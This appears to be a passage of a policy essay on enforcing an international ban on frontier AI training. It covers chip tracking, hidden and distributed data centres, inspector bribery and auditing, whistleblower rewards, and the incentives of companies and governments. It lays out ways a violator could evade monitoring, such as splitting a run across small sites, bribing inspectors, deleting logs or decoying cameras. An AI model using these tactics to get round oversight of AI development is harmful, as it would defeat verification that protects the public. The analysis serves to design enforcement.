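Investigators can also look for the chips instead of the building. About 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips can be traced to the company that owns them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, who use Epoch AI's figures. Chinese customers hold another 1.1 million, and smaller or unknown owners hold 3.4 million. These figures appear to be in H100-equivalents, not physical chips, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Google about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total.

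Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Even a cluster 1% that size could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 290 days.

These counts are estimates, and nobody has checked serial numbers. Epoch AI starts from chip makers' revenue and divides it among the largest customers, using the makers' statements and analysts' guesses. In April 2026 it corrected a mistake in how it handled Oracle's chips, which had inflated the category of other owners by about a million H100-equivalents. The error was about as large as the whole stock that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain unaccounted for. Smugglers may have taken a similar amount to China in 2024 and 2025, though Epoch AI's estimate ranges from 300,000 to 1.6 million.

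Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is or what it is computing. Epoch AI has matched only 15% of the total to particular sites, though it looked only for large ones. Five American companies own more than 70% of the world's AI computing capacity, and a government could order them to hand over their records of where each chip went. Those records would be much better than anything Epoch AI can get. Prohibition agents had no comparable source of information about stills.

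The count also goes out of date quickly. The 20.2 million covers chips sold by the end of 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped chips for Google equivalent to another 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The longer governments wait to start a register, the more chips already sold they will have to find.

### Why new chips are easier to track

New AI chips are also easy to track because few companies can make them. TSMC makes most of the advanced processors and joins each one to its fast memory in a single package. No other company offers a comparable packaging service at the same scale. The memory comes from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron.

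An inspector could record each chip's serial number at the factory and check it again after testing, packaging and installation. If a factory refused inspectors, its suppliers could stop delivering machines and memory. As a last resort, governments could halt production, which would require closing only a handful of plants.

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly for this reason. But inspectors would have to follow the chips all the way to the data centre, because the servers in the Super Micro case left the factory lawfully.

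If the tracking worked, the hidden stock of chips would stop growing. Governments would have to search for old chips mainly when the agreement began, and some of the chips they missed would break down each year.

China's own chip industry complicates this, because inspectors would need access to its factories as well as TSMC's. The industry's main shortage is fast memory. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's supply will be 73 times Huawei's in 2026 and 11 times in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much as Nvidia. That would severely handicap Huawei in competing for customers, but it would matter much less to a government that wants to break a training ban once. At the rate used in the table, the existing Huawei site in Inner Mongolia could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in just under a year.

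Other suppliers' records could help find sites that the chip records miss. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that data centres need many specialised components besides chips and the companies selling them keep records. They also suggest inspecting new data centres during construction to check for hidden rooms meant for undeclared computers. They do not expect such methods to find every site whose owner tries hard to hide it.

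### Training with less computation

Other estimates of how fast training requirements fall are close to the one the treaty's drafters use. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes Epoch AI's finding that requirements halve about every eight months, and a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that they fall to about a quarter each year.

A much higher estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an analysis by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where the treaty's drafters work. For each level on an index of model ability, it tracks the smallest training run that has reached that level so far. By this measure, the computing power needed to reach a given level falls sixtyfold a year, or by half every two months.

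The sixtyfold figure depends on how much weight its author gives to different levels of ability. It also measures how quickly developers can match abilities that others have already achieved. This is often easier than achieving them for the first time, because a latecomer can copy published methods and train on a stronger model's answers. The figure may therefore be a reasonable guide to how quickly a violator could reproduce an existing model, but a poor guide to how quickly one could build something new.

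The difference affects how long inspectors could rely on satellites. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips running for 290 days, at a site just large enough for satellites to find. If the compute required falls to a third each year, 1,000 chips could train the model in the same 290 days after about two years of progress. If it falls sixtyfold each year, that point would come in less than seven months. A fixed compute threshold would not cover the smaller run, and a threshold that fell at the same rate would soon apply to sites too small for satellites to find.

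Chip failures would not offset this. If a tenth of the hidden chips failed each year while the computation needed to train a model of a given ability fell to a third, the remaining chips could still train 2.7 times as many such models as the year before.

The price of using AI has fallen even faster than training requirements have, by most estimates. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling thirteenfold a year. In early 2025, a model that scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, another model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

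That is the cost of running a finished model, and it does not measure the cost of training one. The price of an answer falls when chips get cheaper, when sellers accept lower profits, or when a developer makes a smaller model that needs less computation per answer. A developer can even spend more on training to get a small model that is cheap to run, in which case the price of an answer falls while the training run grows and becomes easier for inspectors to find.

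Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these causes in *The Price of Progress*. They found that the price of a given level of performance was falling five- to tenfold a year, or about threefold after allowing for competition and cheaper hardware. The threefold figure is close to Epoch AI's estimate for training, but it too is based on the prices people paid to use models.

A training ban would not necessarily stop the improvements. Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 training innovations used in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computation each had taken to discover. He considered limits as strict as eight H100s, half the number the draft treaty would let anyone keep, and concluded that limits on computation alone are unlikely to slow this research dramatically.

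### Training spread over several sites

A developer could split its chips among many small sites. Twenty sites with 500 chips each would hold 10,000 chips, but each site would draw only half a megawatt, the same as two of the sites that Clymer's program missed. If the twenty sites could work together without losing time, they would finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 290 days. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may need to monitor fairly small data centres for this reason, even though a lawful developer would normally use a few large ones.

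The violator's difficulty is communication. In the usual training method, groups of chips work on different pieces of data, then combine their adjustments to the model before the next step. For a model of 100 billion numbers, each stored in two bytes, one full set of adjustments is 200 gigabytes, which takes 160 seconds to send over a fast business line of 10 gigabits a second. If the computing for each step takes ten seconds, the chips spend more than 90% of their time waiting.

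Researchers are working on methods that let sites exchange adjustments much less often. If each site could train alone for 500 steps, it would compute for 5,000 seconds and then wait 160, losing only about 3% of its time. But the copies of the model at different sites drift apart between exchanges, so the run may need more computation to produce an equally good model. How well these methods can work is one of the main uncertainties in enforcing a low threshold.

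Spreading the run out also creates evidence. Chips in a single building exchange data over internal cables, which outsiders cannot observe, but chips at twenty sites have to use outside lines, much as Roy Olmstead's business had to use the telephone. Investigators might notice large amounts of data moving regularly between the same group of small buildings, although many lawful companies produce that pattern too. The violator also needs twenty leases, twenty electricity supplies and more technicians.

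### What intelligence agencies and informants could add

Intelligence agencies have sharper satellite images than public researchers, and they also intercept messages and recruit people inside foreign companies and ministries. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public research suggests.

Nobody outside government can check how much better the agencies are. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to count China's chips from public information, and expresses only a hope that the US government secretly maintains a credible estimate.

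Informants are more likely to expose a site that many people know about. Suppose 50 people know what a site is for, and each has a 2% chance of reporting it in any year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it within a year is 64%. With ten people it is 18%. A reward would raise both figures. But a smaller site needs fewer people, so an informant is less likely, and satellites are also less useful for finding it.

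How easily a data centre can be hidden also depends on whom it is hidden from. A company hiding one from its own government has to trust engineers who could safely report it to the police. A government hiding one from a foreign rival can employ people it has already vetted and imprison anyone who talks. The rival's intelligence agency may still find out, but it must then decide whether to show its evidence to other countries, which could expose its source.

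## Whether better pay and auditing keep inspectors honest

Finding a data centre achieves little if its owner can pay the inspector to report that nothing is wrong. Governments usually try to prevent this by paying inspectors well or by checking their work. Checking has worked better, and good pay helps mainly when inspectors who lie run a real risk of being caught.

### Giving inspectors something to lose

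The economists Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, argued that enforcers should earn more than they could elsewhere. Dismissal would then cost them something, and the fear of it could outweigh a bribe. Olken (2017), in *Corruption Lecture*, writes their argument as a condition. In the notation used earlier for Prohibition agents, an inspector refuses a bribe when

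*w* − *v* > *B* × (1 − *q*) ÷ *q*.

Here *w* is the inspector's pay, *v* is what the inspector could earn elsewhere, *B* is the bribe and *q* is the chance of exposure. An exposed inspector loses both the job and the bribe, whereas in the Prohibition examples the agent keeps the money. If the bribe is $100,000 and the chance of exposure is one in four, the job must pay over $300,000 more than the alternative. If the chance is one in two, $100,000 more is enough, and if there is no chance of exposure, no salary is high enough.

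Such premiums are expensive, so Becker and Stigler suggested selling the job. A new inspector would pay a fee equal to the premium, and so earn only the market wage overall. In theory, a government could then set the premium very high and audit almost nobody. Olken points out that a government holding a large fee would be tempted to dismiss the inspector without cause and sell the job again.

### What a data-centre inspector would need

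The draft treaty sets no pay for its inspectors, so the figures here are invented. Suppose an inspector could earn $200,000 a year at a technology company, expects to remain an inspector for five years and would pay $1 million to avoid prison. The table shows the lowest inspector's salary at which refusing the bribe makes financial sense.

| Bribe | 5% chance of exposure | 25% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
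| $100,000 | $380,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| $1 million | $3.8 million | $600,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| $10 million | $38 million | $6 million | $2 million | $222,000 |

Where the table shows $200,000, the threat of prison is enough without extra pay. To deter a $1 million bribe when the chance of exposure is 25%, the inspector must have $3 million to lose. Prison accounts for $1 million of that, and the other $2 million has to come from extra pay of $400,000 a year for five years.

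Doubling an inspector's salary does little to deter bribery when exposure is unlikely. At a 5% chance of exposure, a raise from $200,000 to $400,000 increases the smallest bribe worth taking from about $53,000 to $105,000. With the salary still at $200,000, a 50% chance of exposure would increase that minimum to $1 million.

Pay alone can't keep inspectors honest when the violator is rich. Ten thousand H100s cost roughly $300 million at 2025 prices, so a $10 million bribe would add only about 3% to that cost. If a bribed inspector had a 25% chance of being exposed, deterring the bribe would take a salary of $6 million a year. Paying that to the 1,680 inspectors needed to staff 200 facilities around the clock would cost about $10 billion a year.

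The prospect of losing the same salary also deters some inspectors much more than others. An inspector paid $250,000 a year who could earn $50,000 at home would lose $1 million over five years if dismissed. One with a standing offer of $500,000 a year from an AI company would lose no income. The people best able to recognise a disguised training run are likely to have the best outside offers.

Whether an inspector takes bribes also depends on how honest his colleagues are. Olken describes a model in which the chance of exposure equals the share of officials who are honest, because honest officials report corrupt ones. In that model, the inspector on $200,000 refuses a $1 million bribe only while more than half of the office is honest. A short crackdown can therefore have a lasting effect if it pushes the honest share above that threshold. A new inspectorate would have a strong reason to hire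 carefully from the start, which the Prohibition force did not do.

### Higher pay without more checking

Ghana doubled its police officers' pay in July 2010, partly to reduce bribery on the roads, and left most other officials' pay roughly unchanged. Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang's *Do Higher Salaries Lower Petty Corruption?* uses this raise to test whether better pay makes officials more honest. It draws on records of 2,147 truck trips between the Ghanaian port of Tema and Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso, from 2006 to 2012. At each stop, the driver wrote down who had demanded money, how long the argument took and how much he paid.

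Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang compared the change in police behaviour after the pay rise with the change among Ghanaian customs officers on the same roads, and then with the change among officials across the border. Relative to the customs officers, the police spent 19% longer asking for each bribe. The amount they took per stop rose by about a quarter. They also let more trucks go without paying, but they stopped trucks more often, so drivers paid about as many bribes as before, though each bribe was larger.

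A taxi driver in Accra offered the researchers an explanation: the pay rise had made policemen "more important", and they now expected the income of important people. Relatives may also have asked them for more money. Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang could not observe either motive directly. They also warn that police bribes may already have been rising faster than customs bribes, but even if so, the pay rise did not reduce them.

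The result does not refute Becker and Stigler, because Ghana raised police pay without increasing enforcement against corrupt officers. Higher pay does little to deter bribe-taking if officers are unlikely to lose their jobs over it. The bribes also differed from those a chip inspector would be offered. The drivers had their papers in order and paid less than a dollar on average to end a delay, whereas a data-centre owner would be paying a large sum to hide a crime.

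Better pay had more encouraging results in the public hospitals of Buenos Aires, which Olken covers in his lecture. Di Tella and Schargrodsky compared the prices that hospitals paid for identical supplies before and after the city began a crackdown on corruption in 1996. Prices fell by about 15% during the first nine months, when auditing was most intense, then rose again by about a third of that drop. Purchasing officers' pay made no clear difference to prices before the crackdown or during its first phase. In the later phase, when auditing was less intense, officers whose pay was 10% higher relative to what they could earn elsewhere paid about 2.5% less for supplies.

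That roughly matches the table for the data-centre inspector. Pay makes the most difference when the chance of exposure is moderate, because a modest premium is too small to matter when exposure is very unlikely, and even poorly paid officials behave when it is nearly certain. But the city did not assign salaries at random, and Olken doubts that this study will settle the question.

*Effects of Public Sector Wages on Corruption*, a World Bank paper, cites some studies that link higher wages to less corruption and others that find no significant effect. Pay also affects who applies. In a Mexican experiment that Olken describes, recruiters offered 5,000 pesos a month in some randomly chosen places and 3,750 in others. The higher offer attracted applicants who scored slightly better on a measure of commitment to public service, so there was no sign that it drew mainly people who cared about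 money.

### Checking the people who check

The Indian state of Gujarat requires its dirtier factories to hire private auditors, who measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports too many violations may lose customers. Factories were paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost around 40,000 to do properly. Some auditors were evidently making up readings.

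In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system on 473 factories over two years. They left half the factories under the old rules. For the other half, they chose auditors at random and paid them a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then returned unannounced to remeasure a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate earned 35,000.

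Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of the factories in one comparison met the limit for particles in smoke, but the independent engineers found that 59% of the same factories exceeded it. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, and the factories reduced their pollution, presumably because the regulator would now find out.

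Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and reported more honestly where the new rules applied. This makes it unlikely that the reform just attracted more honest firms. But the researchers introduced all the changes as a package, so the experiment can't separate the effect of random assignment from the effects of better pay or rechecking. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped.

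Gujarat's rules already looked strict. An auditor could not serve the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the licence of anyone who filed false reports. Rotation did little good because the factory also chose the replacement. In the alleged Super Micro scheme, the defendants similarly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, which would have been much harder if someone else had chosen the auditor.

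Frequent audits may still leave a good deal of corruption. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government money. He told randomly chosen villages that government auditors would definitely visit, while the others kept the usual 4% chance of an audit. Engineers later dug samples from the roads, checked local prices and asked villagers about wages to estimate what each road had really cost.

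The promise of an audit reduced the share of money that went missing from roughly 28% to 19%. Losing 19% is still a lot for villages that knew an audit was coming. Olken found the auditors reasonably honest, since their findings tended to agree with those of his engineers. They reported at least one problem in 90% of villages, usually something like a missing receipt, which was suspicious but not enough to convict anyone.

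Audits worked better where a village head faced an election within two years and could lose office over a bad report. They also changed the form of the corruption. The auditors did not check who got jobs on the project, and in audited villages the project head's relatives were 14 percentage points more likely to work on it. Some may have been good workers, but Olken thinks favouritism is the more likely explanation. A data-centre owner could similarly promise an inspector a well-paid job in a few years instead of handing over cash.

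### Nuclear inspectors and Iraq

The closest existing model for a chip inspectorate is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether governments are diverting nuclear material to weapons. It has fewer than 300 inspectors for about 1,300 nuclear sites. They work for the agency, not for the countries they inspect, and are paid on the United Nations scale, which aims to match the best-paid national civil service. Most professional staff can stay for only about seven years, which limits how much they would lose if dismissed. The inspected country can refuse individual inspectors.

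A corrupt IAEA inspector would struggle to hide a violation alone. Inspectors usually visit in pairs or teams. They compare the operator's accounts with their own measurements, and they leave cameras and seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. Laboratories in several countries analyse dust and material samples that carry code numbers to hide their origin. Other staff in Vienna compare the results with the country's declarations.

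Iraq ran a large secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s while accepting IAEA inspections. Inspectors went to Tuwaitha, the main nuclear research centre, about twice a year to check that Iraq still had its declared reactor fuel, which it did. They had no routine right to enter other buildings on the site, some of which housed secret uranium enrichment work. Iraq also built larger enrichment plants elsewhere and never declared them.

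After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq. Within months, with help from a defector and foreign intelligence, they uncovered the country's uranium enrichment programme. That June, Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of a team photographing trucks loaded with enrichment equipment.

Inspections in Iraq failed before 1991 mainly because inspectors lacked access and information. There is no public evidence that Iraq bribed them, and it hardly needed to, because an honest inspector could check every gram of declared fuel and still miss an undeclared factory. The agency could in principle have demanded a special inspection at an undeclared site, but it had never used that power to look for a secret one, and member governments had not given it enough intelligence to know where to look.

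More thorough checking of declared sites might have caught some of Iraq's cheating. Inspectors visited one reactor only twice a year, which left Iraq plenty of time to secretly put home-made fuel into it and extract a few grams of plutonium from that fuel. But under the old rules, even the best-paid and most honest inspectors could not have reached the main enrichment programme, and under similar rules they could not reach a hidden data centre. The IAEA has since obtained wider access in most countries and made much more use of dust samples, which can reveal undeclared work with uranium, but computation leaves no comparable residue.

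### Teams, rotation and repeat checks for chips

The draft treaty pairs American and Chinese inspectors, but this gives less protection if the same two people stay at a data centre for years, because the developer then has time to find out what they want.

Random assignment would make it much harder to corrupt both inspectors in a pair. Suppose a treaty body has 50 inspectors from each of two countries and picks one from each at random for every visit. If a developer has bribed three from each country, both inspectors will be corrupt in only about one visit in 280. With a permanent pair, bribing two people would protect the developer every day.

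Moving inspectors between sites is better than ending their careers early. Short careers made Prohibition agents cheaper to bribe and would do the same to inspectors, who would also be more eager to please a possible employer. But constant movement would lose the advantage of a resident inspector, who learns what is normal at a site and may notice when something changes. Residents could handle daily monitoring while randomly chosen visitors checked their reports.

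Repeat checks would also make higher pay more effective. Suppose a second team rechecks one report in five, as in Gujarat, and catches 80% of the false ones it rechecks. A single false report then has a 16% chance of exposure, and the inspector in the earlier example would need a salary of about $10.5 million to refuse a $10 million bribe. A training run of 10^26 FLOP on 10,000 H100s takes about ten months. If hiding the run requires a false report every month, the chance that the inspector is caught at least once rises to 83%, and a salary of about $420,000 is enough.

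Checking inspectors with a second team works only if that team can still find evidence. A factory that pollutes on Monday will often be polluting two weeks later, but a developer could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP on the same chips in three days and delete the records. The site would need to store its logs where neither the operator nor the first inspector could alter them.

Instruments can help keep inspectors honest. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors count the chips in a data centre and install cameras, mainly to make sure no chips leave. If cameras and power meters send their readings directly to both governments, a bribed inspector can't remove a reading afterwards. The operator might still rewire the meter or put a dummy server in front of the camera, so inspectors would have to examine the instruments, preferably with a different team each time.

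The Indonesian audits suggest that the rules should also make violations easy to prove. Unusual electricity use, like a missing receipt, is weak evidence because a developer can offer many innocent explanations for it. A registered chip that is no longer in the building is much harder to explain. If the law made its unexplained absence an offence in itself, inspectors would not have to prove what somebody had done with the chip.

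### Paying people to report violations

Technicians and managers often know about a violation before any inspector does. The draft treaty offers them no money for reporting it, but Aaron Scher, one of its drafters, views rewards more favourably in later work. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), he examines 28 ways of enforcing limits on AI research and considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering probably the most effective for finding secret projects.

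His model is a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties the government collects. It has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. People can report anonymously, and the law protects them from retaliation by their employers.

A reward on that scale could easily exceed a bribe. If a developer paid a $1 billion penalty, the person who reported it would receive at least $100 million, ten times the largest bribe in the earlier table. The developer would also have to keep paying everyone who knew enough to claim the reward for their silence. Inspectors should be eligible too, because an inspector who is offered a $10 million bribe has strong evidence of a crime.

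However, a reward set as a share of the penalty is worth nothing if the government cannot collect the penalty, which is likely when the violator is a shell company or a foreign state. A treaty body would therefore need its own fund and a guaranteed minimum payment. Large rewards could also tempt people to invent violations or to threaten an honest company with a false report, so a second team should confirm the violation before anyone is paid.

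Becker and Stigler wanted to go much further and let private enforcers take over much of law enforcement. *The Private Enforcement of Law*, a reply to their article, argues that private enforcement is clearly preferable in fewer areas than they believed. A training ban seems poorly suited to it, since private investigators could not demand entry to a data centre or read its logs, so rewards would supplement official inspectors.

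Whistleblowers also need a way to report that bypasses their superiors. In Olken's Indonesian study, some villages received anonymous comment forms about the road project. The forms reduced missing money only where schools handed them out, because village officials elsewhere could steer them to their supporters. An AI company's internal complaints office might have the same weakness.

### When the inspector works for the violator

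The case for better pay and auditing assumes that the inspector's employer wants accurate reports. Scher and Thiergart expect the most capable violators to be governments, and a government running a secret training project may also employ the inspector checking it. It can order the inspector to sign a false report without offering a bribe, and it decides whether anyone will investigate.

High pay then has the opposite effect from the one Becker and Stigler intended. An inspector who earns $50,000 a year more than the alternative and expects to stay five years would lose $250,000 by disobeying the government's order, and might go to prison for revealing a state secret. National audits do not help much either, because the government can give the auditors the same order.

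Foreign inspectors are the obvious safeguard against a government that hides its own project. If the US government is hiding one, the American inspector on a mixed team may well cooperate with it, leaving the Chinese inspector as the only real check, and the same applies in reverse in China. The host government can still follow foreign inspectors, threaten them or delay their visas. Their own governments may also give them other work, such as spying. American intelligence used UN weapons inspections in Iraq during the 1990s to spy on Saddam Hussein's government, which made later demands for access easier to resist.

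A government employee who wants to expose a secret project would need more than protection from dismissal. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's nuclear centre, revealed its weapons work to a British newspaper in 1986. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison. The draft treaty's offer of asylum could protect someone who leaves the country in time, but many people with access to secret projects cannot travel freely.

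Scher also suggests that national leaders publicly declare secret AI projects a serious offence, even for people acting on orders. He cites James Schlesinger, who as CIA director in 1973 ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's legal powers and received almost 700 pages of reports. But Schlesinger wanted to know about the abuses, whereas a leader running a secret AI project could make such a declaration without meaning it.

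Foreign governments would therefore need the right to inspect places that the host has not declared. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members that right, but according to Scher no country has yet used it, so there is no record of how a major government would respond.

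## What companies and governments would gain by breaking a training ban

The more a forbidden model is worth to violators, the harder they would press inspectors. Prohibition agents faced millions of customers, each willing to pay a little for alcohol that anyone with a stove could make. Only a few companies and governments want to train frontier models, although more than a billion people use them. A training ban would therefore have far fewer potential violators, but each would have far more to gain.

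### Would existing models satisfy users?

Brewers could legally sell near-beer during Prohibition, but it lacked the alcohol most customers wanted, and some bars added a shot of spirits to it. A ban that leaves existing AI models in use takes away much less. People could still use chatbots to write letters or fix software, and the draft treaty allows enough further training to keep old models reasonably up to date.

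Recent sales at OpenAI give a rough idea of how customers respond to a disappointing new model. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company ended November 2026 with about $50 billion in annualized revenue, the same as two months earlier and 20% less than it had hoped for. Insiders mostly blamed the weak debut of its latest model, GPT-6.2. Customers kept paying but did not spend more. A training freeze might similarly hurt AI companies' growth more than their current sales.

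Customers might be even more content under a ban, because no lawful competitor could offer them anything much better. Many already do without the best model. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter partly because of competition from cheaper models, many of them Chinese, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026).

Large customers would also hesitate to buy from a company that was breaking the law. Unlike someone buying a bottle from a bootlegger, a bank that builds its software around a model needs a contract and a supplier it can sue. Anthropic's five biggest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and nearly half its revenue came through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, 2026).

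Some demand for forbidden services would remain. Anthropic estimated that 5 to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage rules. That is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of the about $33 billion it took in over nine months. These customers may not have wanted a more powerful model, but their spending suggests that a less scrupulous seller could find buyers.

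The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act might create more of this demand than the treaty would. If the Act's list of forbidden abilities covers models already on sale, people would lose tools they use every day, much as drinkers lost legal alcohol in 1920.

### How much money is at stake

Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier. OpenAI's reached $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion when it went public in November. The companies' suppliers also have a lot at stake. Nvidia's data-centre sales were already about $51 billion in the three months to October 2025.

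Despite these figures, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, and OpenAI lost $13.5 billion on the same measure. Investors are paying for the profits they expect later, which depend heavily on better models.

A company that broke the ban would gain only the extra profit from a better model, because it could lawfully keep selling its old ones. Suppose a company with Anthropic's current revenue of about $68 billion a year trains a forbidden model that raises its revenue by a tenth, and half the increase is profit. It would gain $3.4 billion a year, or about $10 billion if the advantage lasts three years.

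A company might also break the ban to avoid ruin. Anthropic has signed contracts to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing power. That is about thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. It could use much of that capacity to run models it has already trained, but it presumably signed the contracts expecting to grow. Congress paid brewers nothing for the breweries it closed in 1920, but a government that banned training could reduce the temptation to break the ban by letting companies cancel such contracts or by sharing the cost.

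Selling a forbidden model adds a risk, because competitors and inspectors would ask how the company had made it. The company could claim to have found a better training method, and inspectors could not reliably disprove this by examining the finished model. The company could instead keep the model private and use its answers to train a smaller, legal one, which would be safer but probably less profitable.

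### What would deter a company and its executives

The next table shows how likely punishment must be for its expected cost to exceed the hypothetical gain of $10 billion.

| Punishment | Chance of punishment needed to deter |
|---|---|
| $1 billion fine | No chance is high enough |
| $20 billion fine | More than 50% |
| $100 billion fine | More than 10% |
| Dissolution of a company worth $1.5 trillion | More than 0.7% |

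A company may doubt that the government would carry out a threat to dissolve it. Dissolving Anthropic would cut off its customers and wipe out the savings of shareholders who knew nothing about the violation. If executives think the government would dissolve the company in only one case out of fifty, and would otherwise do little, the expected cost of being caught falls to $30 billion. The threat then deters only if the chance of being caught is above one in three. A smaller punishment that everyone expects the government to impose could deter better.

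Dissolution is also a weak threat against a company that is about to run out of money, because its owners would lose their investment anyway. Lawsuits have the same limitation, because a company cannot pay more than it owns, even if its model does far more damage. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz considers legal liability vital but insufficient, because "the incentives do not line up" (*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026).

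Prison is harder to treat as a business expense. Suppose an executive expects a forbidden model to add $100 million to the value of her shares, and would pay $20 million to avoid each year in prison. For her, a two-year sentence is equivalent to losing $40 million, so it would not deter her even if conviction were certain. Twenty years, the maximum in the Sanders and Casar bill, is equivalent to losing $400 million and would deter her if the chance of serving it were above one in four, but judges rarely impose the maximum.

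The engineers are easier to deter. An engineer who expects a $500,000 bonus, and would pay $500,000 to avoid each year in prison, would refuse to take part if the chance of a two-year sentence were above 50%, or the chance of a twenty-year sentence above 5%. A company can't train a frontier model without engineers, and prosecutors could offer them leniency in return for evidence against the executives. But the company might promise to pay their legal fees and support their families, as the owners of large stills did.

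Companies also have to consider what their competitors might do. American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to a passage by Dario Amodei quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). A company that suspects a competitor of training in secret may expect to lose customers by obeying the law. A few early convictions could therefore reassure companies that obey the ban, as well as deter others from breaking it.

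### Why fines do not deter governments

Nobody can force the United States or China to pay a fine. If either did pay, the money would come from its taxpayers, and the officials who ordered the training run would lose nothing. The main risk for a government that cheats is that its rival will stop observing the ban too.

Suppose two rival governments each decide whether to obey a ban. The table gives invented scores for how good each outcome is for one of them. In the first two columns of scores, that government worries only about falling behind. In the last two, it also believes that if anyone cheats, there is a 10% chance of a disaster with a score of −100.

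| Choice | Rival obeys, no disaster | Rival cheats, no disaster | Rival obeys, 10% risk | Rival cheats, 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | 10 | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| Cheat | 12 | 4 | 0.8 | −6.4 |

A government that sees no danger does better by cheating, whatever its rival does. One that fears a disaster prefers to obey if its rival obeys, but would cheat if it were sure the rival was cheating. With these scores, it obeys as long as it thinks the chance of the rival cheating is below about 72%, so it can obey even when it thinks the rival will probably cheat.

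Inspections could persuade even the unworried government to obey. If the rival discovers the violation and starts its own training run, the cheat's score falls from 12 to 4. Cheating is then the better choice only if the chance of discovery is below one in four. This assumes the rival finds out in time to catch up. The prospect of discovery a year later would not deter a government that expects its secret project to produce a decisive advantage within weeks.

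A deal between the United States and China could therefore change both governments' incentives if they took the danger seriously and could check on each other. So far they have agreed to talk. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" only because President Trump prefers that name for AI in general. Neither statement mentions limits on training.

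Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi Jinping said at the summit that AI must develop under human control (*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*, 2026). Their public statements are a poor guide to what either government would do in secret, but a president who sees no danger has little reason to give up an American lead.

That lead would complicate any deal. Amodei thinks American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A freeze would leave China slightly behind indefinitely, and one secret training run might be enough to close the gap. China might therefore demand access to American models before it signed. The United States would no longer be able to use its better supply of chips to move further ahead, and Scher and colleagues accept the loss of its technological lead as a drawback of their treaty.

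Once the two leading countries stopped, others would have an incentive to take the lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that without worldwide enforcement, the next closest developer would catch up in a couple of years. Their proposal would offer member countries security and access to computing for permitted uses, and threaten the rest with sanctions. This might persuade a country that has to import its chips, but it would take much more pressure to persuade one that had its own supply and thought it was about to overtake both superpowers.

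### Would an American ban send the work abroad?

ITIF argues that a ban in the United States alone would give China a decisive lead in the most important technology of the coming decades, without removing the dangers. During Prohibition, smugglers similarly brought in whisky from Canada, and a forbidden model would be even easier to bring in because a developer could train it abroad and send a copy over the internet.

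However, the United States could forbid its own companies to train large models anywhere. Five American companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity, and American law would still apply if they moved a training run to a data centre abroad. Researchers could still resign and join a foreign company, but they could not take hundreds of thousands of chips with them.

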